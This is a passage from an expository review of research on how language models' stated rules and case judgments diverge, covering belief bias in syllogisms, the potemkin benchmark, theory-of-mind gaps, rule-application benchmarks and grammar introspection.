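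The easiest task gave a premise such as "if puddles are bigger than seas" and a choice between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". The second completion follows from the premise, though it is false in the real world. The researchers detected no content effect on accuracy in people or in any of the models, but nearly all answers were correct, which left little room for an effect to appear. The models' confidence, however, was generally lower when the conclusion contradicted common knowledge.

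Syllogisms were harder, and content affected the accuracy of people and of all five models. As in 1983, the main effect was that people and models tended to accept an argument with a believable conclusion, whether or not the argument was valid. The answers of Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model depended more on content than on logic. When nonsense words replaced the real ones, GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla strongly tended to call every argument valid, so removing the content did not reveal sound reasoning.

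The third task was Wason's, and everyone had to choose exactly two cards. One realistic rule was that passengers leaving the US must have shown a passport, and one arbitrary rule was "if the cards have a plural word, then they have a positive emotion". People did no better than chance overall, but the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance only on the realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people and had larger content effects, although for two of the five the advantage of realistic rules was only marginally significant. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, while models did this less and more often chose a card on which the "if" part of the rule was false.

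People and models tended to find the same problems difficult, even after the researchers controlled for whether the content helped. The relationship was weak, with correlations of roughly 0.12 for the puddles task and 0.26 for syllogisms when converted from the reported test statistics. In these two tasks, models were also less confident about problems that people took longer to answer. These results make it likely that some of the same features make problems hard for both, but they are far from showing that people and models reason in the same way.

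Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the effects in models. The models may have copied human mistakes from their training text. Or relying on what is believable may help a model predict text, most of which is believable, just as it helps people in everyday situations. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers didn't vary the training text.

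### Newer models

By late 2025, the size of the effect varied widely between models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models on syllogisms where logic and intuition agreed and on ones where they conflicted. Twelve models did better when the two agreed, and the average advantage was 10.8 percentage points. The advantage was below 2 points for the best models and 46.9 points for one of the weakest.

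Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside ten open-weight models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Their 1,280 syllogisms included valid arguments with premises that contradict what any model knows, such as "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs", from which it follows that some dogs are cats. (As is traditional for syllogisms, the researchers assumed that each category has at least one member.) If $A$ is accuracy on each kind of argument, they define the content effect as

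$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{\text{valid, plausible}} - A_{\text{valid, implausible}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, implausible}} - A_{\text{invalid, plausible}})\big].$$

A value of 0 means plausibility makes no difference on average, and a value of 1 means it determines every answer. The next table converts the results for two models into acceptance rates, which can be compared with the students' answers.

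| Percentage accepted | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 100 | 61 | 33 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct answer | 97 | 61 | 9 | 3 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 95 | 93 | 1 | 0 | below 0.02 |

By the same formula, the students in the three 1983 experiments had content effects of 0.65, 0.39 and 0.50. The comparison is rough because the arguments were different. The students mostly went wrong by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Qwen3-14B rarely did this when it answered directly, and its mistakes were mostly rejections of valid arguments with implausible conclusions. An evaluator therefore can't assume that belief will shift a model's verdicts in the same direction as a person's,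 or by the same amount.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find how a model represents validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations for arguments that the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The difference is a vector that points from "invalid" to "valid". They built a plausibility vector the same way, from single statements that the model called true or false.

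They then measured how closely the two vectors align, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the two models they examined closely, validity and plausibility scored between 0.48 and 0.64. As a control, they compared validity with two other distinctions, including the one between harmful and harmless requests, which scored between −0.17 and 0.13. So the overlap between validity and plausibility is not just a general resemblance among yes-or-no questions.

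The overlap also affects what the models answer. Adding the plausibility vector to the activations in certain late layers often changed a verdict from "invalid" to "valid", and subtracting it often did the reverse. The validity vector could also change whether a model called a plain statement true. Across models and prompts, the content effect tended to be larger when the two vectors were more similar. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues, who traced the parts of a network involved in syllogisms and found that models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content, but that world knowledge interferes with them.

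Bertolazzi and colleagues do not know why the two vectors overlap. They conjecture that most valid arguments in training text also have true premises, which leaves too few valid arguments with false premises for a model to learn the difference between validity and truth.

Beyond syllogisms, content also affects how models apply various rules of propositional logic (the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not"), according to a 2025 study by Balappanawar and others cited by Bertolazzi and colleagues.

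### Attempts to remove the effect

Based on the table above, one possible remedy is to let the model reason before it answers. This significantly reduced the content effect across all ten models, but it did not significantly change how closely the validity and plausibility vectors matched. Reasoning therefore seems to limit the consequences of the overlap without removing the overlap itself.

Written reasoning doesn't always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) told models to go step by step and to "ignore the meaning, realism, or plausibility of the statements". The models often produced steps that looked logical but ended at the believable answer. In one example, the model relied on the fact that birds are not cows instead of arguing from the premises. The test limited responses to 512 tokens (a few hundred words), much less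 than current reasoning models typically use on hard problems.

A model trained to reason at length did better on a related test. *DERELAB* (2026) measures confirmation bias, here meaning a tendency to keep an earlier belief when new evidence contradicts it. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, and for most models it was larger when the problems involved default rules. With extended thinking turned on, Qwen3-32B had almost no bias on these problems (a gap of 0.008). Revising a belief is a different task from judging whether an argument is valid, but both require the model to set aside what it already accepts.

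Another approach changes the model's activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on the plausibility task from its average on the validity task, and added the difference while the model judged arguments. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, this reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. These figures imply that accuracy rose from 64% to about 79% on arguments where belief and logic conflict and fell from 99% to about 86% where they agree, so the intervention mostly shifted errors from the first group to the second.

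A competition in 2026, SemEval-2026 Task 11, rewarded systems for being accurate and unbiased at the same time. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the main English task had 960 syllogisms, divided evenly among the four combinations of validity and believability, and scored each system by

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + CE)}.$$

This keeps good average accuracy from masking a strong bias. It also lets a system's score improve when its errors become more evenly spread, even if it gets no more answers right.

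Some entrants avoided asking a language model for the final verdict. In the UFAL-CUNI system, a language model translates each sentence into logical notation, and the theorem prover Prover9 decides whether the argument is valid. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that rewriting each argument as an abstract structure before judging it substantially reduces the content effect. Believability can't influence a purely symbolic proof, but it could still influence how a language model translates the premises.

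### Membership and similarity

Content can also affect the simpler inference that a member of a category has the category's properties. For example, if dogs have a certain hormone, corgis should have it too. The psychologist Steven Sloman reported in 1998 that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds. People seemed to rely on how similar an animal was to a typical bird as well as on whether it was a bird.

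*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tested this in four open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The study used an invented property so that the models could not rely on facts they already knew. A typical question was "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Half of the pairs matched a category with a real member, and the rest matched it with a non-member that was either similar, such as bees for birds, or dissimilar, such as cabinets for birds.

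All four models' answers depended on membership. In the tests that used a measure of similarity based on human judgments, the models gave the right answer on 79 to 85% of pairs. But the probability they assigned to "yes" also rose with similarity, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.68. Part of this correlation reflects membership itself, since members of a category tend to resemble it. Even among members and non-members taken separately, though, the models on average gave "yes" a higher probability for the more similar items. In most cases this did not change the answer, since the average probability of "yes" was mostly above one half for members, even dissimilar ones, and seldom above it for non-members.

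Rodriguez and colleagues also looked inside the models for activations that represent whether one thing is a kind of another. They copied these activations from one question to another and checked whether the answer changed as it should. It did 80 to 85% of the time on a balanced set of questions, but only 63 to 67% of the time when all the members were dissimilar to the category and all the non-members were similar to it. The part of the network that represents membership therefore seems to also represent similarity.

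Property inheritance is close to a test of a general rule, but a model that is unsure whether penguins are daxable has not necessarily made a mistake. The premise was "birds are daxable", without the word "all", so it could be a default rule, and penguins are a plausible exception. If the premise had been "all birds are daxable", the same uncertainty would be an error.

### Where case judgments are likely to go wrong

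These experiments keep the form of a problem fixed, change its content, and mark the answers against a key. Nobody asked the models to state a rule, so the results cannot show that a model's stated rules are more reliable than its case judgments. They do give a reason to expect more wrong case judgments when the correct verdict is hard to believe, and fewer when it is easy to believe.

The choice of cases can therefore greatly change a disagreement rate. If Qwen2.5-32B stated the correct definition of validity and a program applied it perfectly, every disagreement would be a wrong case judgment. Based on the model's direct answers in the table, the disagreement rate would be about 1% on arguments where belief and logic agree and about 36% on arguments where they conflict. An equal mixture would give 18%. Someone who tested only arguments where belief and logic agree would conclude that the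 model judges validity almost perfectly.

Cases where belief and logic agree can also hide a wrong rule. Suppose the model instead states that an argument is valid whenever its conclusion is true. This rule gives the correct verdict in all such cases. Where belief and logic conflict, the rule always gives the wrong verdict, and most of the model's case judgments contradict it. But in 36% of these conflicting cases, the model also judges by belief, so its judgment matches the rule's wrong verdict and comparing the two doesn't reveal the error.

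Even with a correct rule, a model that has to apply the rule itself can also reach the same wrong verdict twice, because belief in the conclusion could distort both the derivation and the case judgment. Deriving the verdict with a program avoids this. Replacing the real terms with nonsense words might also help, but this method needs its own check because GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla tended to call nonsense arguments valid regardless of their form.

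## Correct rule, wrong answer on the case

Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to state rules, a step missing from the experiments on content effects, and then tested whether models that had defined a concept correctly could also use it. The seven models, all from 2024 and early 2025, gave wrong answers to more than a quarter of yes-or-no questions about concepts they had defined correctly.

### Keystone questions

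The study starts with exams for people. A teacher can't test a student on every possible poem, so she asks a few questions about haikus and assumes that a student who gets them right understands haikus. This works if people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways and each leads to a wrong answer on the exam. For example, a student who thinks a haiku has a 5-8-5 pattern will get any question about the length of the second line wrong.

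Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have, including mistaken ones. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of questions for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

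A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. This guarantee covers only the interpretations in $\mathcal{F}_h$. A model that misunderstands the concept in a way no person does could answer the same questions correctly and still answer others incorrectly, and those incorrect answers are its potemkins.

The main experiment used one keystone question per concept, which asked the model to define it. Mancoridis and colleagues justify this by saying that if someone can clearly define a haiku, we trust that they understand haikus.

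The formal definition of a potemkin covers even simple slips. Someone who defines a haiku correctly but miscounts the syllables in one poem has passed the keystone and then given a wrong answer. To exclude such cases, we would have to separate slips from misunderstandings, which the benchmark does not do for models.

### The benchmark and its results

The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model defined every concept and then did three tasks:

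- Classifying: say whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
- Generating: write an instance that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
- Editing: change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance, for example by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The researchers collected 3,159 labelled items, about two-thirds of them classifications. They marked 94.2% of the models' definitions as correct. The "potemkin rate" measures how often a model failed at a task involving a concept it had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

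These numbers are on different scales. Someone who guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification rate to make guessing score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. They did not double the other two rates, so the models actually made fewer mistakes when classifying than when generating or editing. (The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues prints 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.)

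The next table gives the percentage of wrong answers with the doubling removed. The figures for each subject are simple averages over the seven models.

| Percentage wrong | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |
| Overall, as published | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

Game theory had the fewest classification errors and by far the most generation errors. Some of its generation prompts required a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, or a game in which a player chooses an action with a given probability at equilibrium. Building such a game takes calculation as well as knowledge of the concept. Some prompts required every payoff to be different, and a model that understands the concept can still break that condition. These results are also imprecise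 because each model generated only one response per concept.

Classification is the closest of the three tasks to a case judgment. If a correct definition always implies the labelled answer, every classification error in this experiment is a disagreement in which the rule is right and the case judgment is wrong. So the study is good evidence that such disagreements were common in these models. It can't show whether disagreements predict errors, because the researchers kept only the correct definitions and marked the case judgments against an answer key.

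In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly stated the triangle inequality, which says that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. When asked for a possible third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave a length that doesn't work, since the third side must be between 5 and 9. In another example, it correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme. But when it completed such a poem, it ended the third line with "soft", although the first ended with "out". Asked separately, it recognised that the two words don't rhyme.

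### Objections to the benchmark

Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give these combinations of right and wrong answers, but they did not give people the same test. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions without learning to apply them. Mancoridis and colleagues answer a similar concern, that the tasks might be too hard for people, with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. They picked these examples to illustrate the point, so the examples are weak evidence about the other errors.

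People can also make mistakes with a rule in front of them, as most did in Wason's card task and many did in the 1983 syllogism experiments. They might still do much better than 72.5% on the benchmark's own questions, as the LessWrong critique suggests, but someone would need to measure that.

The classification labels for psychological biases are also debatable. They come from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three hired experts judged whether each post showed a particular bias, and the majority decided, so a model that agreed with a lone dissenting expert would be marked wrong. Experts accepted about 84% of the examples of biases that the models wrote, which makes the labels look more doubtful. But this does not prove that the labels are wrong, because writing a clear example is easier than judging an ambiguous post. Removing the biases would lower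 the share of wrong classifications only to about a quarter.

The LessWrong critique also suggests that the doubling was meant to make the numbers look bigger. There is a reasonable case for doubling, since being wrong half the time on yes-or-no questions shows no knowledge, while being wrong half the time when writing sonnets shows some. But a reader who takes 0.55 to mean 55% wrong answers will think the error rate is twice what it is. The critique makes the opposite mistake by halving all three columns. Gemini 2.0's generation score of 1.00 for game theory means that all of its examples failed, not half of them.

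One definition may also be too weak a test, so the researchers simulated a stricter keystone that required up to four correct classifications as well as the definition. The chance that a model would then answer ten more questions correctly rose from 0.19 to 0.40. These figures look low partly because ten correct answers in a row is a high standard. A model that is right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it only about 20% of the time.

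The benchmark's most important limitation today is that its results come from older models. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026, so its percentages may greatly overstate the errors of current ones.

### Two automated measures

Mancoridis and colleagues also tried having models check themselves. They added two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering.

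The first measure is incoherence. A model writes five instances and five non-instances of each concept, then classifies each one in a separate query. The score is twice the share of examples on which the model contradicts itself. It averaged 0.22, so models contradicted themselves on about 11% of their own examples. GPT-4o did so on 32%. Claude 3.5 scored 1.04 on game theory, slightly worse than guessing. This test compares two ways of using a concept and doesn't involve a definition. The larger set of consistency tests that Mancoridis and Hitzig published in 2026 also compares ways of using a concept.

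The second measure starts with a question from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If the model answers correctly, it writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them. It then grades its own answers in a separate query. Since a lenient grader might approve everything, the model also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error and grades that. The researchers count a potemkin whenever the grade differs from the expected one. The average score, again doubled, was 0.62, and the researchers call it a lower bound on the true potemkin rate.

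The number of times a model rejects its own answer is a lower bound on the number of mistakes it makes. Each rejection means that either the answer or the grade is wrong, so the model has made a mistake. If the model approves a wrong answer, it has also made a mistake, but the procedure doesn't count it.

The first step is sound when the question has one clear answer, but it shows only that a pair of outputs contains an error. The error may be in the grade, as it is in the paper's illustration. There, a model generates the answer that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers, then marks it wrong. The answer is right, because the children of brothers are first cousins, the grandchildren are second cousins and the great-grandchildren are third cousins.

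The answers with planted errors need a different argument. If the model approves one, it may have overlooked a small mistake, or it may have failed to add the mistake, leaving the answer correct. Neither failure has to come from misunderstanding the concept, since a person who knows what a cousin is can still miss a wrong word when proofreading.

Doubling the score makes it even harder to interpret. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly and successfully adds an error to a copy of each answer. It then grades all 200 versions, wrongly rejecting 31 correct answers and wrongly approving 31 incorrect ones. Those 62 unexpected grades are 31% of the total, which doubles to a score of 0.62, although the model answered every question correctly. If we count every output (100 answers, 100 altered answers and 200 grades), 62 of 400, or 15.5%, are wrong. The score is therefore not a minimum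 for the share of wrong answers, although the undoubled 31% is a minimum for the share of graded pairs that contain some error.

The same model can also score very differently on the two measures. On the first, o3-mini scored 0.03, one of the best results, meaning it contradicted itself on about 1.5% of its examples. On the second it scored 0.66, so a third of its grades were unexpected. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were the two most incoherent models on the first measure but had two of the three lowest scores on the second.

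The tasks are different enough to make this possible. A model can do well on the first by writing obvious textbook examples and recognising them later. For the second, it has to write and answer new questions, plant subtle errors and find them again. The published score combines wrongly rejected answers with missed errors, so it doesn't show which of the two made o3-mini do so badly. A model can be near the top on one measure and far from it on the other, so they can't both be measuring a single quality called understanding.

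### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) later found a much larger gap in *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and emotions to others and to reason about how these affect behaviour. They distinguish recognising what someone believes (explicit theory of mind) from using that belief to predict or evaluate what that person does (applied theory of mind).

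The SimpleToM test has 1,147 very short stories, each followed by three questions with two answer options. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, what she will do next, and whether it would be reasonable for her to do what an unaware person would do.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered the first kind of question correctly 99.4% of the time. It predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time and judged it correctly 26.2% of the time, an average of 27.5% on applied questions. Its average across all three kinds was 51.5%, which alone would have made it look as if the model were guessing throughout.

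"Mary doesn't know about the mould" is a fact about one story, and these questions don't ask the model to state the general rule that people act on what they believe. The study therefore tests whether a model uses a fact it can recognise, which is similar to, but not the same as, testing whether it uses a rule it can state.

Guessing would have scored about 50% on the applied questions, so a model that scores 27.5% is systematically choosing the wrong option. The wrong prediction is always what Mary would do if she knew about the mould, so the model answers as if she knew everything the reader knows. The scoring method may also have contributed, because it picks the option whose words have the higher total log-probability, which tends to favour short options. But that can't be the whole explanation, because SimpleToM found a similar pattern in the frontier models it tested. Saxena and colleagues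 report that those models recognised mental states more than 95% of the time but scored below 50% on predictions and below 25% on judgments.

The researchers tried several ways to close the gap. One is a reminder, which places the question about what the character knows, and the model's own answer, before the applied question. Another shows the model a worked example from a similar story. A third briefly trains a small set of added weights on such an example, then resets them before the next question. The table gives Llama's accuracy, with the judgment figures in the two reminder rows calculated from the published averages.

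| Help given to Llama-3.1-8B | Predicting behaviour (%) | Judging behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Reminder | 63.2 | about 34 |
| Worked example | 66.0 | 14.0 |
| Reminder and brief training | 69.7 | about 34 |

The reminder produced most of the improvement, even though it contained only information the model had already given in its own answers. Brief training without the reminder raised accuracy on predictions only to 37.1%. The worked example was always a prediction question, and it made judgments worse, so it may partly have taught the model which kind of option to pick. Llama's judgments stayed below chance with all of these methods. GPT-oss-20B, a larger open-weight model, started at only 3.1% on judgments and reached at most 42.2%, with worked examples from other kinds of stories.

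The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. For the three models in the study, it ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points on SimpleToM, and from slightly below zero to 8.5 points on OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters. DynToM follows two characters through five scenes and has questions about what they think or feel in a single scene and how this changes between scenes. Qwen-2.5-7B did 7.3 points better on the questions about change, which the researchers count as applied, than on the single-scene questions.

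This reversal may only mean that the single-scene questions were harder for Qwen. A gap in accuracy between two sets of questions partly reflects how hard each set is, which can widen the gap as well as reverse it. SimpleToM makes a fairer comparison than DynToM because its three questions are about the same story and each has two options. The reversal could still be real, though. Riemer and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models*, also conclude that a model can be good at predicting others without being good at adapting to them, or the other way round.

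All three models in the October 2026 study were small (7 to 20 billion parameters), and the basic test did not let them reason in writing. Reasoning seems to help with some of these questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models consistently did better on questions about beliefs and intentions but had no clear advantage on questions about desires, where a model that answered without reasoning tied for the best score.

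### Not retrieved, misapplied or overridden

A model that can state a correct rule may still get a case wrong for any of three reasons. It may not *retrieve* the rule, as when it judges whether 5,274 is divisible by 9 without using the digit-sum test. It may retrieve the rule but *misapply* it, for example by adding the digits wrongly. Or the content of the case may *override* the rule, as when belief bias leads a model that can define validity to accept an invalid argument.

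To separate these causes, one can first put the correct rule in the case question. If the error disappears, the model probably had not retrieved the rule. If it remains, one can keep the logical form and replace the content with something the model has no expectations about. If the error then disappears, this suggests that the content was overriding the rule. If it survives both changes, this suggests that the model is misapplying the rule.

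Neither change fully isolates one cause, since putting the rule in the question also hints that the rule matters. But they separate the causes better than the potemkin benchmark does. Its classification questions name the concept without defining it, so a model's errors on them could have any of the three causes. Repeating those questions with the model's own definition included would show how many of the errors come from failing to retrieve it.

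The reminder in the SimpleToM experiment is a test of this kind, with a fact in place of a rule. It reduced Llama's wrong predictions from 71.1% to 36.8%, so about half of these errors seem to have come from the model not using a fact it could recognise when asked. The model made the other half even when reminded of the fact. DynToM gives stronger evidence that supplying the right information may not be enough. Even when given a table of the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions for every scene, Qwen answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly, and Llama only 22.0%.

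*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, August 2026) isolates misapplication more directly with RuleWorld, a benchmark built from 4.94 million invented rules, such as "if X is happy, then X will go to the forest". A model can't have learned these rules in training, so it has to use the ones in the prompt. Questions need a single rule, up to eight rules applied separately, or a chain of up to four steps in which each conclusion feeds the next.

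In one experiment, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 received only the rules that each question required. They answered between 74% and 90% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and on whether the rules were in English or logical notation. The models didn't have to retrieve rules or filter out irrelevant ones, so the remaining 10% to 26% of answers were wrong because the models misapplied the rules.

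The models may have misapplied far fewer than 10 to 26% of the rules, because an answer had to match the correct one exactly and most questions needed several rules. A model that misapplied 3% of rules, with independent errors, would get 22% of eight-rule questions wrong. The content of the rules could also have caused some of the errors. The researchers deliberately chose rules that defy common sense, including one in which entering a forest sets something on fire, and a model may be less likely to follow such a rule even when it is written in the prompt.

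The same three models did even worse when they had to pick the relevant rules out of 1,000 in the prompt. Their average scores were between 46 and 67%, with each type of question weighted equally, as in the other experiment. Newer models also had difficulty with the 1,000 rules. GPT-5.5 answered 98% of single-rule questions correctly when the rules were in logical notation, but only 35% of questions that needed a chain of rules. Searching a long prompt is different from recalling a rule learned in training, so these figures don't measure how often models fail to recall rules they know.

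Evidence that familiar content overrides a rule is harder to find outside the syllogism experiments. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave models observations from an imaginary world in which force equals mass times *velocity*. In four of five trials, Gemini returned to the real law, F = ma, although the observations contradicted it. GPT-5.5 found the right rules in all five of its trials but presented them in a redundant, disorganised way in three. The models had to discover the rule from observations, so Gemini's errors show a familiar law overriding evidence. This is similar to familiar content overriding a stated rule, but not a direct example of it.

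More realistic problems produce similar mistakes. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found that even strong models often apply a familiar formula when a condition stated in the problem makes it invalid, such as a location where the formula doesn't hold. During long calculations, most of the models also broke constraints that they could state correctly. The broken constraints look like misapplication. The cause of the formula mistakes is less clear, because a model may know the formula's limits and use it anyway, or it may never have recalled them. Asking the model separately when the formula applies, and then including its answer in the problem, would help to distinguish these two causes.

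## Correct answer on the case, wrong or missing rule

A model can also judge a case correctly but state a wrong rule or none. In people this is often harmless. English speakers reject "every child have studied" even if they can't state the agreement rule it breaks. But correct answers can also come from a bad rule. A student who solves every practice problem with a trick that works only on those problems will fail the exam.

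### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber described experiments in which people learned an artificial grammar, a set of rules for building strings of letters. A simple one might require a string to start with T, continue with any number of Ps (or none), and end with TS. TTS and TPPTS follow this grammar, and TPST does not. Reber's grammar was more complicated, and participants memorised strings that followed it without being told that it existed. He then told them that the strings obeyed rules and asked which new strings obeyed the same rules. They judged about 79% of the new strings correctly, when guessing would have given 50%, but they could say little about the rules.

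Reber called this implicit learning and argued that people had unconsciously absorbed the abstract structure of the grammar. In a later experiment he changed the letters but kept the grammar, and earlier practice still helped people memorise the new strings.

Other psychologists doubted that the knowledge was abstract or unconscious. In 1984 Dulany, Carlson and Dewey asked participants to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and the marks could account for the accuracy of the judgments. Reber and his colleagues replied that the marks might be guesses, since the instructions required participants to mark something. In 1990 Perruchet and Pacteau found that people who had studied only pairs of adjacent letters did nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings. But knowing which pairs are common isn't enough to know the grammar. In the simple grammar above, TPTPTS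 breaks the rules, yet every adjacent pair in it also occurs in some correct string, so someone who relied on pairs would accept it.

Psychologists still disagree, partly about what would show that knowledge is unconscious. Two lessons from the dispute apply to testing models even though it is unresolved. Asking "what is the rule?" can miss partial knowledge that a narrower question would bring out, and accurate judgments can come from something simpler than the rule.

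### Right grids from unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. Each puzzle demonstrates a change with a few coloured grids shown before and after it, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each gave a rule and a finished grid in a single response. The researchers sorted the rules by whether they captured the intended idea, fitted the demonstrations but missed the idea, or did not fit the demonstrations.

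The table covers the runs in which models could reason at moderate length and use Python. In the text version, each colour appears as a digit from 0 to 9.

| Percentage | Right grid, text | Right grids with an unintended or wrong rule, text | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 28 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

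People in an earlier study got 73% of the grids right, and only about 7% of their right grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. That share rises to 9% if we exclude the 19% of people's rules that the researchers could not classify, which is still far below the models' share. However, people worked from images and the models worked from digits, and nobody has checked whether people working from digits would take the same shortcuts as the models.

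In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest if there are several. The rule fits the demonstrations, and Claude's grid was right, but this was luck. For an invented row, 3, 5, 8, both rules give 5. If the row is 5, 3, 8, the middle digit is 3, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

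Comparing Claude's rule with its answer would not have exposed the problem, because the rule implies the grid Claude produced. Such agreement was typical in text, where the stated rule matched the model's own grid on 92 to 98% of puzzles, though the models gave both in one response, which makes agreement easier. The rules o3 gave also varied between attempts. Across three runs of the same 48 puzzles, its answers were all right or all wrong on 81%, but its rules fell into the same group every time on only 54%.

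With images, by contrast, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misread the size of the grid or the position of an object, so most of these failures seem to be errors in reading the image. Grid accuracy therefore made o3 and Gemini look better at abstraction in text than their stated rules did, and made all three models look worse in images.

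### Grammar in use and grammar in answers

A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can test its grammar without asking it a question. If the model gives "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied", it has the agreement right on that pair. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this measure with direct questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" In six models, all now obsolete, the probabilities were nearly always more accurate. The two measures agreed less as the task moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

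*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) repeated the comparison on 1,048 sentence pairs with 21 open-weight models. Probabilities were more accurate than answers to questions in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but less accurate in models with 70 billion or more.

The two measures still conflicted often. Song and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that each measure is right on 85% of pairs. Independent errors would make them agree on

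$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$$

of pairs, and a kappa of 0.25 raises this by a quarter of the remaining distance to 100%, to about 81%. So two measures of the same model's grammar, both fairly accurate, would conflict on about one pair in five. When the two error rates are equal, as here, kappa is also the correlation between the errors. A correlation of 0.25 is far below the 0.906 that Fortuna and Bertalanič found between repeated answers from one model, though that was on a very different task.

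Song and colleagues also asked whether a model's answers reveal anything specific to that model. If they do, the answers should match the model's own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start. The answers about grammar were informative about grammar, but they matched the near-identical model's probabilities just as well.

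Both studies compare two kinds of judgment about particular sentences, and neither had a model state a rule of agreement. Still, their results make it plausible that a model can follow a rule when it writes but misstate it when asked.

### Stating a rule learned from examples

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) showed models short lists of words, with each list labelled true or false by a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The models had to label new lists and, separately, state the rule. Some of the new lists had changed capitals or a misspelling, to check that the model's labels followed the intended rule.

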